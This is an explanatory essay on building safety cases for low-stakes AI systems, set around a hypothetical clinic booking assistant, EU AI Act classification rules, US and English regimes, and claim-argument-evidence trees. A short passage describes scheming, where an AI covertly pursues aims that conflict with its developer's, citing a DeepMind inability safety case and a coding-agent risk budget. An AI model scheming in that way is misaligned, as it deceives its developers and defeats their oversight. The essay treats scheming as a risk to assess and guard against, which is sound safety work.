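# Safety cases for low-stakes AI systems: how to justify the claim that unreliable outputs cannot cause serious harm

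## What is claimed when an AI system is called low-stakes?

A developer who calls an AI system low-stakes claims that some of its outputs will be wrong but none will cause serious harm. This is more modest than promising that every output will be right. Developers can seldom promise that, because AI systems that learn from data make mistakes, and many answer the same question differently on different days. A developer can justify the low-stakes claim with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used safety cases.

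A hypothetical clinic uses an AI assistant to draft replies to patients' messages about booking, moving or cancelling appointments. A receptionist looks over each draft and sends it. Most mistakes are a nuisance, such as offering Tuesday to someone who asked for Thursday. But now and then a patient mentions chest pain in a booking message, and offering that patient an appointment next week is a much more serious mistake. Whether the assistant is low-stakes depends mostly on what happens to such messages.

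### Reliability and safety

Reliability is how often the outputs are right. Safety is whether harm follows. A contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list, in the thread *Does "reliable" mean "safe" and or "secure" or neither?*, separates the two with a pair of imaginary programs. One does its job 99 times in 100 and kills, on average, 0.2 people per run. The other does its job only 80 times in 100 and never harms anything when it fails. If all the deaths come from failed runs, the arithmetic is:

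harm per run = share of runs that fail × average harm per failure

Multiplying the failure rate by the average number of deaths per failure gives 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 expected deaths per run for the reliable program and 0.20 × 0 = 0 for the unreliable one. If the reliable program failed a tenth as often, it would still cause an average of one death every fifty runs, while the unreliable program could fail much more often and stay harmless. Work on accuracy lowers the share of runs that fail, but a low-stakes claim is mainly about the average harm per failure.

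The formula leaves out harm that occurs when nothing has failed. In a column for Communications of the ACM, safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while polluting its surroundings. Leveson holds that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, meaning that the software did what its makers asked but they asked for the wrong thing. The same could happen at the clinic. If its specification asks only for a polite reply with the next free slot, a draft that offers the patient with chest pain an appointment next Thursday is correct. For a low-stakes claim, "wrong" therefore has to cover any output that is unsafe to act on, whether or not it meets the specification.

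*Safety*, a textbook chapter on machine learning products, draws a practical lesson from the same distinction, using an example from Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas in time makes even a thin-walled tank safe. The chapter advises developers to treat every machine-learned model as an unreliable component and design the rest of the system to prevent harm.

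The valve is a barrier. In an AI system, a barrier is anything outside the model that stops a wrong output from causing harm, such as a filter on incoming messages, a limit on what the system may do, or the receptionist who reads the draft. Barriers guard against hazards. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) defines a hazard as a situation which could give rise to harm, and gives the example of a syringe pump set to the wrong dose rate. At the clinic, the hazard is an urgent message that staff treat as routine. This may not lead to harm, since the patient may call an ambulance anyway.

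Risk combines severity, which is how bad the harm would be, with likelihood, which is how often it can be expected over a given period of use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends aviation's risk grid as a model for AI. The grid sets five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, against five levels of likelihood, and the tolerated likelihood falls with each step up in severity. Leveson distrusts the figures used in such exercises. In virtually every accident in the hundreds of reports Leveson has examined, a probabilistic assessment of the system had ruled the accident out, usually in the very form in which it then happened. This is a reason to ask where a likelihood comes from, but it is still necessary to say how much harm is tolerable.

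### Three meanings of the word

People who call a system low-stakes may have any of three things in mind, and they often do not say which.

They may mean that no single wrong output can do serious harm (the single-output sense). The clinic's assistant would be low-stakes in this sense if every message that mentioned a symptom went straight to a nurse, because the remaining mistakes would be about dates and times.

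People who call an AI system low-stakes may mean, in a legal sense, that its use falls outside the category that a law treats as high-risk. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). One of the Act's tests is whether a system is a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, makes this depend partly on the purpose that the provider (the EU's term for the developer) sets for the system. A system meant solely for user assistance, convenience or service efficiency does not fulfil a safety function.

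Calling an AI system low-stakes may instead mean that only a large number of errors could cause serious harm. An assistant that slightly overstates waiting times is low-stakes in this cumulative sense. One patient who reads the wrong figure loses little, but if thousands read it over a year, many might give up on seeing a doctor.

The clinic's assistant can be low-stakes in one of these senses and not in another. Its purpose is service efficiency, so it is low-stakes in the legal sense unless another legal test applies. But it fails the single-output sense, because the patient with chest pain could die if the receptionist sends a single draft that tells them to wait. Suppose the clinic adds a filter that passes every message containing an alarming word to a nurse. The assistant then handles only slower problems, such as an infected wound that the patient describes as "a bit sore". One draft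 that delays this patient by a day does no serious harm, but three in a row may. Three is not a large number, so the assistant now meets the single-output sense but still fails the cumulative one.

The legal sense can depend on a system's declared purpose, while the other two depend on what follows from a mistake. A system that the law lists as high-risk may have barriers that stop every wrong output from reaching anyone, and an unlisted system may have none. A favourable legal classification is therefore weak evidence about how much harm a system's mistakes could cause.

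The single-output and cumulative senses have their own weakness, because both use the word "can" to claim that serious harm is impossible. According to the chapter *Safety*, hardly any system can guarantee that an accident will never happen, and a developer who promises this will be unable to prove it. Evidence could support a claim about a rate instead: within a stated scope, the system's wrong outputs, singly or together, do not lead to serious harm at more than a tolerated rate. The scope consists of the users, tasks, inputs, permissions and system version for which the claim holds. If one of them changes, the claim may no longer apply. Leveson gives an example in a Communications of the ACM column. The navigation software of the Ariane 4 rocket was perfectly safe there, but when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, it led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite.

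### Harmless in this use, or incapable of harm?

Much of the recent writing on AI safety cases concerns inability claims, which state that a system is, in the words of Buhl and colleagues, "not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample claim of the same form: "the model cannot perform X harmful capability". Unlike that claim, which is about the model alone, a low-stakes claim is about a model doing a particular job with particular barriers around it.

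The evidence differs accordingly. In an inability argument, as Clymer and colleagues describe it, a red team (people who play the attacker) usually starts by listing the ways the model or its users could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained them. The team then designs proxy tasks that a model would have to pass to be able to carry out those plans. Developers train the model specifically to do these tasks and show that it still fails. The hardest step may be arguing that the red team has not overlooked a much better plan.

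Google DeepMind made an argument of this type for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines it. The argument addressed harm from scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that conflict with its developer's. DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness (roughly, knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm this way, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

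None of this would help the clinic, because a model can fail every test of stealth and still offer a patient with chest pain an appointment next Thursday. Conversely, a model with alarming abilities may be low-stakes when it drafts booking replies, provided that it can only produce drafts and that the barriers hold. The difference matters more as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on inability first and to move on to other arguments as systems grow more powerful. A low-stakes argument does not stop working in that way, because it does not depend on the model being weak.

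The claim that a system is low-stakes depends on the assumption that harm would come from mistakes rather than from misuse or scheming. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a safety case for a coding agent at a company named RobotCorp. The case puts the probability of harm without human malice below 1 in 20,000 and divides that allowance equally between scheming and mistakes, at 1 in 40,000 each. It leaves the mistakes to a separate safety case, and a low-stakes case would serve that purpose. A low-stakes case deals with unintended errors, and a filter that catches nearly all of those may be useless against a person or model trying to get around it. A developer who is also worried about misuse or scheming needs a further argument, or has to show that even the worst output the model could produce would do no serious harm in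 this job.

### How bad is serious?

Every version of the claim contains the words "serious harm", but there is no settled view of what they cover. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, trace how the idea of safety has widened. Safety engineers traditionally counted harm to human health, property and the environment. They emphasised direct and often physical damage, such as deaths, fractures and burns, but also included severe psychological injury like trauma. In discussions of AI, safety has since come to cover new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice (a hiring tool that puts one group at a disadvantage, for example) and the risk of human extinction. It now also covers milder harm, such as anxiety, low mood or dependence on a chatbot.

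Policy documents show the same growth. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) places "rights incidents" beside "safety incidents". An OECD report, quoted by the website beSpacific, lists seven types of harm, including reputational and psychological harm and harm to human rights, but leaves what makes any of them "serious" for further discussion. The AI Act does define a "serious incident". In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and the infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The entry on rights omits the word "serious", so on a literal reading any such infringement counts, however small. The law firm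 DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined.

The argument for a narrow threshold is that people can apply it. Engineers broadly agree on what an injury is, and established industrial standards build on that understanding. Current law does not define psychological harm, and Fearnley and Habli note that this makes it very hard to tell which risks cause it. They also quote John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti made a similar point by asking readers to imagine a workplace safety agency that also had to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. If safety includes everything, a safety case can no longer show which trade-offs a developer made.

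The argument for a broad threshold is that AI systems often cause harm that isn't physical. The EU's amending regulation mentions tools that score applications for public permits, where bias can restrict rights or exclude certain groups from public services. Under a purely physical threshold, such a tool is low-stakes and nobody needs to examine it further. Harm that is mild for most users can also be grave for a few, and a conversational system reaches those few too. Fearnley and Habli add that a broader concept of safety requires developers to state which harms they have considered.

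The threshold for serious harm determines how many systems count as low-stakes. The highest threshold, an event with at least 1,000 deaths, comes from a sketch by Buhl and colleagues about catastrophes from the most capable models. Under that threshold, even the mailing list's deadly program would count as low-stakes, though each failure kills 20 people. The table applies four thresholds to three imaginary systems, each of which causes the harm named in its column heading more often than anyone would tolerate.

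| What counts as serious harm | Clinic assistant that delays urgent care, with lasting injury | Permit scorer that wrongly shuts out one group | Video recommender that causes stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event with 1,000 or more deaths | low-stakes | low-stakes | low-stakes |
| Death, serious injury or severe damage to property | not low-stakes | low-stakes | low-stakes |
| The same, plus grave loss of rights | not low-stakes | not low-stakes | low-stakes |
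| Any of these, plus milder harm to wellbeing | not low-stakes | not low-stakes | not low-stakes |

The top row's threshold makes the label mean very little, while hardly any everyday product would qualify under the one in the bottom row. The third row's threshold is the most defensible because it includes the kinds of harm that policy has added and keeps engineering's original high bar for severity. Under this threshold, serious harm means death, serious injury (including lasting psychological injury), or damage to property, rights or infrastructure that is grave or hard to reverse.

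Deciding which harms are "grave" still takes judgement. For the clinic, someone has to decide how long a delay in urgent care is too long, and how many such delays a year are too many. The developer should write down these limits before testing starts, because almost any system can be classed as low-stakes if the threshold is chosen after seeing the results.

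## Who has to justify the claim, and what evidence do the rules ask for?

In the European Union, developers classify most of their own AI systems without needing advance approval. The AI Act requires a written justification only from developers who claim an exemption for a system that does a job the Act lists as high-risk. This document mainly covers the system's role in a decision, and need not include an error rate or an analysis of the consequences of a wrong output.

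The regulation that amended the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces its official text.

### Two routes into the high-risk category

Article 6 of the Act makes an AI system high-risk in two situations. The first is when the system is, or is a safety component of, a product that falls under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices, and that must pass an assessment by an outside body. The second is when the system does a job listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) stress that this list is exhaustive, so a stand-alone system that does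 an unlisted job is not high-risk in law, however much harm its mistakes could do.

The clinic's assistant is probably such a system. Annex III lists AI that evaluates emergency calls or sets priorities in emergency patient triage. The draft guidelines exclude systems that schedule medical appointments from this entry, partly because scheduling "does not relate to life-threatening emergencies". They include a tool that prioritises patients in an emergency department and a chatbot that assesses how urgently people need a mental health crisis service. This distinction between purposes is sensible, but it lets the developer sell the assistant as a scheduling tool without addressing what happens when a patient mentions chest pain while trying to book an appointment.

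The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The amending regulation postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late. Developers who follow an official "harmonised" standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. By October 2026, according to European Parliament Research, only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers developers' quality management. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. However, developers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

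### The exemption for listed systems

Article 6(3) exempts a system from the high-risk category, even if its use is listed in Annex III, when it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies if the system meets any one of four conditions. The table gives each condition with examples based on the draft guidelines.

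| Condition | Meets it | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" to the person deciding |
| It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Replacing a person's plan with a substantially different one |
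| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review | Comparing completed eligibility checks with earlier ones, for quality control | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions that bear on a claim for benefits | Recommending how to decide the claim |

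The Commission reads these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. An "improvement", for instance, can make a decision clearer but cannot change the legal or economic position of the person concerned. The third condition allows the AI system the most influence, since its findings may lead a person to reopen a decision. But that person must then reconsider the evidence behind the original assessment as well as the discrepancy.

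Article 6(3) begins with a test of risk, but the draft guidelines call for no separate assessment of risk beyond the four conditions. This matters to anyone making a low-stakes claim, because a system that meets one of the conditions may count as posing no significant risk even though "certain risks might remain". The reasoning is that a system with a minor role in a decision seldom changes its outcome.

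A system with a small role often has a small effect, but not always. One of the draft's examples is a system for visa files that puts documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. It can qualify as procedural if it does not rank documents by their value or hide any of them. But if it wrongly marks as a duplicate the only document that proves an applicant's case, a busy officer may skip that document, and the applicant may lose the right to enter the country. A safety case would have to examine how often this happens and whether anyone would notice.

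An Annex III system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The draft describes a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. The tool could meet the third condition, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Sorting people by age or sex need not be profiling, because it involves no prediction or judgement. Profiling also does not make an unlisted system high-risk. If the clinic's assistant predicted which patients were likely to miss their appointments, it would be profiling them, but the ban on exemptions would matter only if the assistant also did a listed job.

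### What the developer has to write down

A developer who relies on the exemption must document the assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and must show it to national authorities on request. Both duties are in Article 6(4), which Osborne Clarke's consolidated text shows unchanged by the 2026 amendments. According to the draft guidelines, the document should contain:

- a description of the system's intended purpose;
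- an explanation of why the system would otherwise be high-risk;
- the condition or conditions that apply, with reasons;
- an explanation of why the system does not profile people.

A careful developer could complete this without running the system once.

The amending regulation also keeps the duty to register exempted systems in a public EU database. Its Recital 22 calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but the regulation shortens the form by deleting points 7 and 9 of Annex VIII, section B. In the Act as adopted in 2024, point 7 was a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk, and point 9 was a list of the countries where it was available. The public can still see that a developer has claimed the exemption and under which condition, but the reasons are now in a document that only the authorities can demand. The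 Commission encourages organisations that buy AI systems to check the database, but a clinic that wants to know why its supplier thinks a system is harmless will have to ask the supplier.

The Act requires much more evidence when a system is high-risk. Under Article 9, the developer must identify the foreseeable risks of normal use and of misuse that could reasonably be expected, and reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The developer must also test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand. This is most of what a safety case needs. A claim that wrong outputs rarely cause serious harm depends on the same kind of evidence, but the Act requires developers to produce it only after they concede that the system is high-risk.

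Article 7 also lists factors the Commission must consider before adding a use to Annex III, including how many people a system could harm, how far they depend on the outcome, whether a person can override the system, and how easily someone could reverse the result. Outcomes that damage health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. Developers don't have to address these factors to claim the exemption, but they would make a better opening for a low-stakes safety case than the four items in the draft guidelines.

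### Convenience features and safety components

The rules for Annex I products come closer to classifying systems by what happens when they fail. The exclusion for convenience features in the new Article 6(1a) applies only if none of the system's uses relates to safety. Under Article 6(1b), a system "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety" counts as a safety component regardless of this exclusion.

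The Act's definition of a safety component covers components that have a safety function and components whose failure endangers people or property, so a developer has to consider both a component's purpose and the effects of its failure. Suppose a manufacturer adds a voice assistant to a hospital infusion pump to read out the menu. The assistant is there for convenience, which points towards Article 6(1a). But if it could read out the wrong dose and a nurse could act on it, Article 6(1b) applies whatever its purpose.

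The provision makes a product's AI high-risk only if the product falls under Annex I and needs an outside assessment. It therefore does not cover a stand-alone booking assistant unless the assistant is itself such a product, for example because it qualifies as a medical device. The words "failure or malfunctioning" also do not clearly cover outputs that follow an unsafe specification. If the clinic's assistant follows its specification and offers the patient with chest pain the next free slot, the developer could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The high-risk rules for such products do not apply until August 2028, so a court ruling on the point may be years away. A safety case avoids this argument if its definition of "wrong" includes outputs that follow an unsafe specification.

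### Intended purpose, disclaimers and human checks

The classification depends largely on how regulators will read a developer's description of its own system. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this classification on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the deadline in the Act. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's page has only the draft. *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for the final version.

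A system's intended purpose is the use the developer describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission warns that a disclaimer in one of these places may not be enough. If the developer presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes them, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding a use in the terms of service does not help if the examples or marketing promote it. If the clinic's supplier wrote "not for triage" in the contract but its website showed the assistant picking out the sickest patients in an emergency department, the contract would not exclude triage from the intended purpose.

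A developer whose safety case covers only booking, moving and cancelling appointments has to describe the same limits everywhere, or the system's legal purpose will no longer match the scope of the evidence. Even a consistent disclaimer only establishes what the system is for, and doesn't stop patients from writing about their symptoms.

A developer cannot make a system "low risk" simply by requiring a person to check its output. Under the draft, a system's purpose determines whether its job is on the list, and human review does not change that purpose. For example, a system that listens to queued emergency calls and alerts a call-taker to those that seem life-threatening is high-risk, even though the call-taker makes every decision. Human involvement can, however, help to show that a system's task is only procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work.

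Under the legal rule, the clinic's receptionist therefore has no effect on whether the assistant does a listed job. In a safety case, the receptionist may matter a great deal as a barrier, but the rule is a useful warning that having a reviewer is not evidence that the reviewer catches errors.

Developers also cannot avoid the category by dividing a system into harmless-looking parts. If several components together materially influence a decision about a person, the draft treats them as one system. A hospital might use one model to extract symptoms from patients' messages, another to compare them with past cases and a third to order the emergency department's queue. The extraction model alone might be exempt as preparatory, but it loses the exemption as part of this chain. The same applies to AI agents that work through linked actions. A component stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable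 and does not feed or structure outputs that influence the individual case. Safety engineers have a separate reason to examine the whole chain, because a small mistake in one part can become a dangerous instruction in another.

Because of the emphasis on purpose, a barrier that makes a product safer can also bring it closer to a listed use. Suppose the clinic's developer adds an AI filter that estimates the urgency of each message and sends the worrying ones to a nurse. The product now does something closer to emergency triage, which is on the list. The filter is probably still outside the list, because the clinic is not an emergency service and booking messages are not emergency calls in the ordinary sense. But the draft does not discuss such a case, and a nervous developer might leave the filter out to keep the classification simple. A fixed list of alarming words would be less of a legal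 worry, since the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. That is a poor reason to choose a word list, because it will miss patients who describe a heart attack in words that are not on it.

### When the deployer takes on the developer's duties

The clinic is a deployer, meaning that it uses a system somebody else developed. Under Article 25, it can become the legal provider, with the developer's duties, by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The last is the most likely for the clinic. If it opened an emergency department and told the booking assistant to decide who should be seen first, it would be using a scheduling tool for triage and would have to meet the duties for high-risk systems itself. It could make this change by rewriting a few lines of instructions,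 without changing the model.

The original developer then stops being the provider of that system but normally has to help the new provider. Under the amended Article 25(2), this help can include technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A developer who has clearly specified that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one has no duty to cooperate or hand over the documentation. A clear prohibition therefore helps the developer more here than it does in the system's classification. With such a prohibition, the Act may give the clinic no right to the failure data just when it has taken on the hardest job. A buyer who might want to extend a system's use should settle access to that data in the contract.

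If an AI system is not high-risk, the Act largely lets the developer and deployer decide who does what. Developers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although they need not guarantee a particular level. Neither has to tell the other how a wrong output could cause harm. A convincing low-stakes claim needs the developer's knowledge of how often the model errs and the clinic's knowledge of whether a nurse is on duty and how long messages wait. It therefore makes sense for the developer to state the conditions the claim depends on and for the deployer to confirm in writing that they hold.

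### Three other regimes

Rules elsewhere put the burden on different people. In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, from the White House Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, makes the agency that uses a system responsible for classifying it. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, with or without human oversight. It also lists purposes that count as high-impact unless the agency finds that the particular use does not fit the definition.

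An agency must test a high-impact system before deployment, write an impact assessment and monitor the system in use. It must also train operators, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. The agency's chief AI officer can waive one of these practices, but only with a written justification based on that system's risks. If a federal hospital used the booking assistant, its agency would have to ask whether a draft reply could in practice determine when a patient receives urgent care. This is a better question than whether the product is a scheduling tool, but someone could still argue from the phrase "principal basis" that the receptionist makes the decision.

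In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a more graduated approach in draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs, so it would not cover the clinic. The company first defines the question the model helps to answer and the model's exact role in answering it. It then judges the risk from model influence, which is the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad the result of a wrong decision would be. The company plans tests in proportion to that risk, carries them out, records the results and decides whether the model is adequate for the role.

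One of the FDA's examples is a model that checks whether vials contain the right volume of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could harm patients, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch independently, which reduces the model's influence and lowers the overall risk to medium. The clinic could reason in the same way. A missed heart attack is serious whatever the system's official purpose, and the assistant's influence depends on what else would bring the message to a nurse's attention. But a company can rate the model's influence as low because of a second check that does not work, so it must have evidence about that check as well as about the model.

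Of these regimes, only England's requires a safety case by name. DCB0129 is a clinical safety standard for manufacturers of health IT systems used in the National Health Service (NHS) and publicly funded social care. Manufacturers must plan how they will manage clinical risk, keep a log of hazards and write a clinical safety case report. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training, oversees the work and approves the documents. A companion standard, DCB0160, places similar duties on the organisation that deploys the system.

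How much work DCB0129 requires depends on the risk, but a manufacturer whose product is in scope must keep a hazard log even if it considers the product harmless. For the booking assistant, an obvious entry would be "urgent message treated as routine", with its possible causes, severity, likelihood and the barriers against it. The deploying organisation would then examine the same hazard in its own setting, where an inbox left unread over a long weekend might be a greater risk than anything in the software.

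### Does self-assessment invite under-classification?

The EU's approach gives developers a reason to classify their systems too low, because an exemption frees them from expensive duties and they judge for themselves whether they qualify. Honest mistakes are likely too. Patrick Sullivan, a vice-president at A-LIGN, expects most developers to go wrong on Article 6(3), according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. A-LIGN sells compliance services and gains from such worries, but the four conditions do depend on fine distinctions, such as the one between supplying information for a decision and recommending it. Outsiders are also less likely to notice an unjustified exemption now that the public register no longer includes the grounds for it.

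The argument for self-assessment is that the burden of imposing full duties on every system would far outweigh the benefit. A developer of a tool that removes duplicate forms would need a risk management system and formal testing to prevent harm that hardly ever occurs. The Commission says that the exhaustive list avoids unnecessary burdens for most systems, and according to the amending regulation, compliance had already proved more burdensome than expected. Self-assessment is still supervised, since market surveillance authorities can re-examine a classification, order corrections and fine a developer who misclassified a system to get around the rules.

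No EU record can yet show how often developers misjudge the exemption, because the high-risk rules for listed systems do not apply until December 2027. The reply is a good argument against imposing every high-risk duty on every system, but it gives little reason not to ask for a short explanation of what a wrong output could do. The developer of the duplicate-form tool could easily write a page naming the worst plausible hazard, the barriers against it and the evidence that those barriers work. The same exercise would immediately expose the problem with the booking assistant. The possibility of a later inspection is a weak substitute, because an authority has little reason to investigate a system that never had to be registered.

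The objection therefore applies most strongly to unlisted systems, for which the Act requires no reasons. DCB0129 shows that a regulator can require a safety case for every product in scope and still let the effort vary with the risk. But it covers one sector with trained safety officers, and a small firm that makes a calendar plug-in would find the same requirement harder to meet. Developers outside that sector can still use DCB0129's hazard log and the FDA's two factors, even where the law does not require them.

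| Rules | Who decides | What is presumed | What must be written down | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, unlisted stand-alone system | The developer | Not high-risk | No classification document | Authorities may re-examine the classification |
| EU AI Act, listed system with a claimed exemption | The developer | High-risk unless a condition applies; always high-risk if it profiles people | The assessment and a register entry | Authorities, on request or by their own evaluation |
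| US memorandum M-25-21 | The federal agency that uses the system | Listed purposes are high-impact | For high-impact systems, an impact assessment; reasons for any waiver | The agency's own reviewers and chief AI officer |
| FDA draft guidance of January 2025 | The company that relies on the model, with advice from the FDA | No fixed class; risk depends on influence and consequence | A plan for testing the model, the results and any departures from the plan | The FDA |
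| DCB0129 in England | The manufacturer, with its clinical safety officer | A product in scope needs a safety case | A risk management plan, a hazard log and a safety case report | The clinical safety officer, then the organisation that deploys the product |

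## How is the safety case put together, and how far can it be trusted?

A developer can write a safety case whether or not a regulator asks for one, and other industries used safety cases long before they were applied to AI. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the British nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, eight years after the Windscale reactor fire. Offshore oil and the railways followed after the disasters of the late 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Safety in such industries had often meant following fixed design rules, which did little to make developers think about the whole system. Under a safety case regime, a system is considered unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it is safe enough.

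Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components:

- The scope sets the limits already described, and it also records which safeguards are running.
- The objectives are the requirements that the system has to meet. They concern outcomes, so "serious harm occurs at most once in a hundred years" qualifies and "the developer followed the testing standard" does not.
- The arguments explain why the evidence is relevant and why it is enough.
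- The evidence consists of test results, analyses, expert opinions and records, with an account of how the developer obtained them.

The developer usually writes the safety case before a major decision, such as a release. Someone else reviews it before it goes to the decision-maker. At the clinic, a doctor from outside the project could review the case before the practice manager decides whether to switch the assistant on. A folder of test reports would be less useful to the manager, who would have to work out alone whether the tests were the right ones and whether there were enough.

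### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers usually draw the argument as a tree. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a common notation called Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Claims near the top of the tree tend to be broad, while those at the bottom are specific enough for evidence to support directly. Arguments are the steps that connect the claims and evidence.

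Decomposition splits a broad claim into narrower ones that cover its parts. A developer might argue that an assistant is safe for patients by showing that it is safe when they book, move or cancel an appointment. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar that is easier to examine. Nobody can yet observe how the assistant will treat next year's urgent messages, so the developer makes a claim about a set of test messages instead.

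Either step can fail even if all the evidence is accurate. The decomposition may leave something out, such as patients using the booking form to ask about their medicines. The test messages may be easier than real ones. CAE records the conditions that a step depends on as side-claims, such as "the test messages resemble those that patients send". Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) observe in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that these conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt, and therefore keep them separate from the other claims.

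A defeater is a statement that, if true, would undermine a claim or its evidence. One defeater for the substitution above is "The developer wrote the test messages, and they name symptoms more plainly than patients do." Writing this down gives the developer something specific to investigate, whereas a general worry that the tests might be unrealistic is easy to put off.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends building the whole argument from five kinds of step. Besides decomposition and substitution, these are concretion (giving a vague term an exact meaning), calculation (working out one quantity from others) and evidence incorporation (stating what a piece of evidence shows directly). The paper distinguishes a measured claim, such as "the assistant handled nearly all the test messages correctly", from the useful claim the developer wants to draw from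 it, such as "the assistant rarely mishandles patients' messages". A reader can then see where the developer moved from one to the other and ask what justified the move. Bloomfield and Rushby generally expect each step to be deductive, so that if the sub-claims and side-claims are true, the claim above them must be true.

The main alternative to CAE is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). It calls claims "goals", arguments "strategies" and evidence "solutions", and it adds separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers find it simpler. GSN has a longer record in high-risk industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. Either notation will do for a tree as small as the clinic's, as long as the assumptions appear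 somewhere on the page.

### The clinic's claim tree

Patients write to the clinic through a form on its website. The assistant drafts a reply using the appointment calendar, but it cannot send the reply or change the calendar. The receptionist sees the message beside the draft and can send the draft, correct it or pass the message to a nurse.

The top claim is that the assistant is low-stakes at this clinic. Concretion turns this into the exact claim that, within the stated scope, wrong drafts lead to serious harm at most 0.01 times a year on average, or once in a hundred years. The clinic's managers and clinicians have to agree on this limit, which applies only to one clinic. If the developer sold the assistant to 1,000 similar clinics on the same terms, there could be ten cases of serious harm a year, and a stricter limit might be appropriate.

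Decomposition splits the top claim into four sub-claims. The table gives the argument, the evidence and one defeater for each.

| Sub-claim | Argument | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope claim: the users, tasks, inputs, permissions and system version are fixed | The tests apply to the system in use only if the two are the same | A configuration record, an attempt to make the assistant send a message by itself, and the clinic's written confirmation of how staff use it | The company that supplies the underlying model changes it without telling anyone |
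| Hazard claim: the developer and the clinic have identified all serious hazards | People with different knowledge, working from different material, are unlikely to miss the same hazard | A hazard log written with doctors, nurses and receptionists, and a review of old messages | A request that looks routine can be dangerous, such as cancelling a blood test that a patient on a risky medicine needs |
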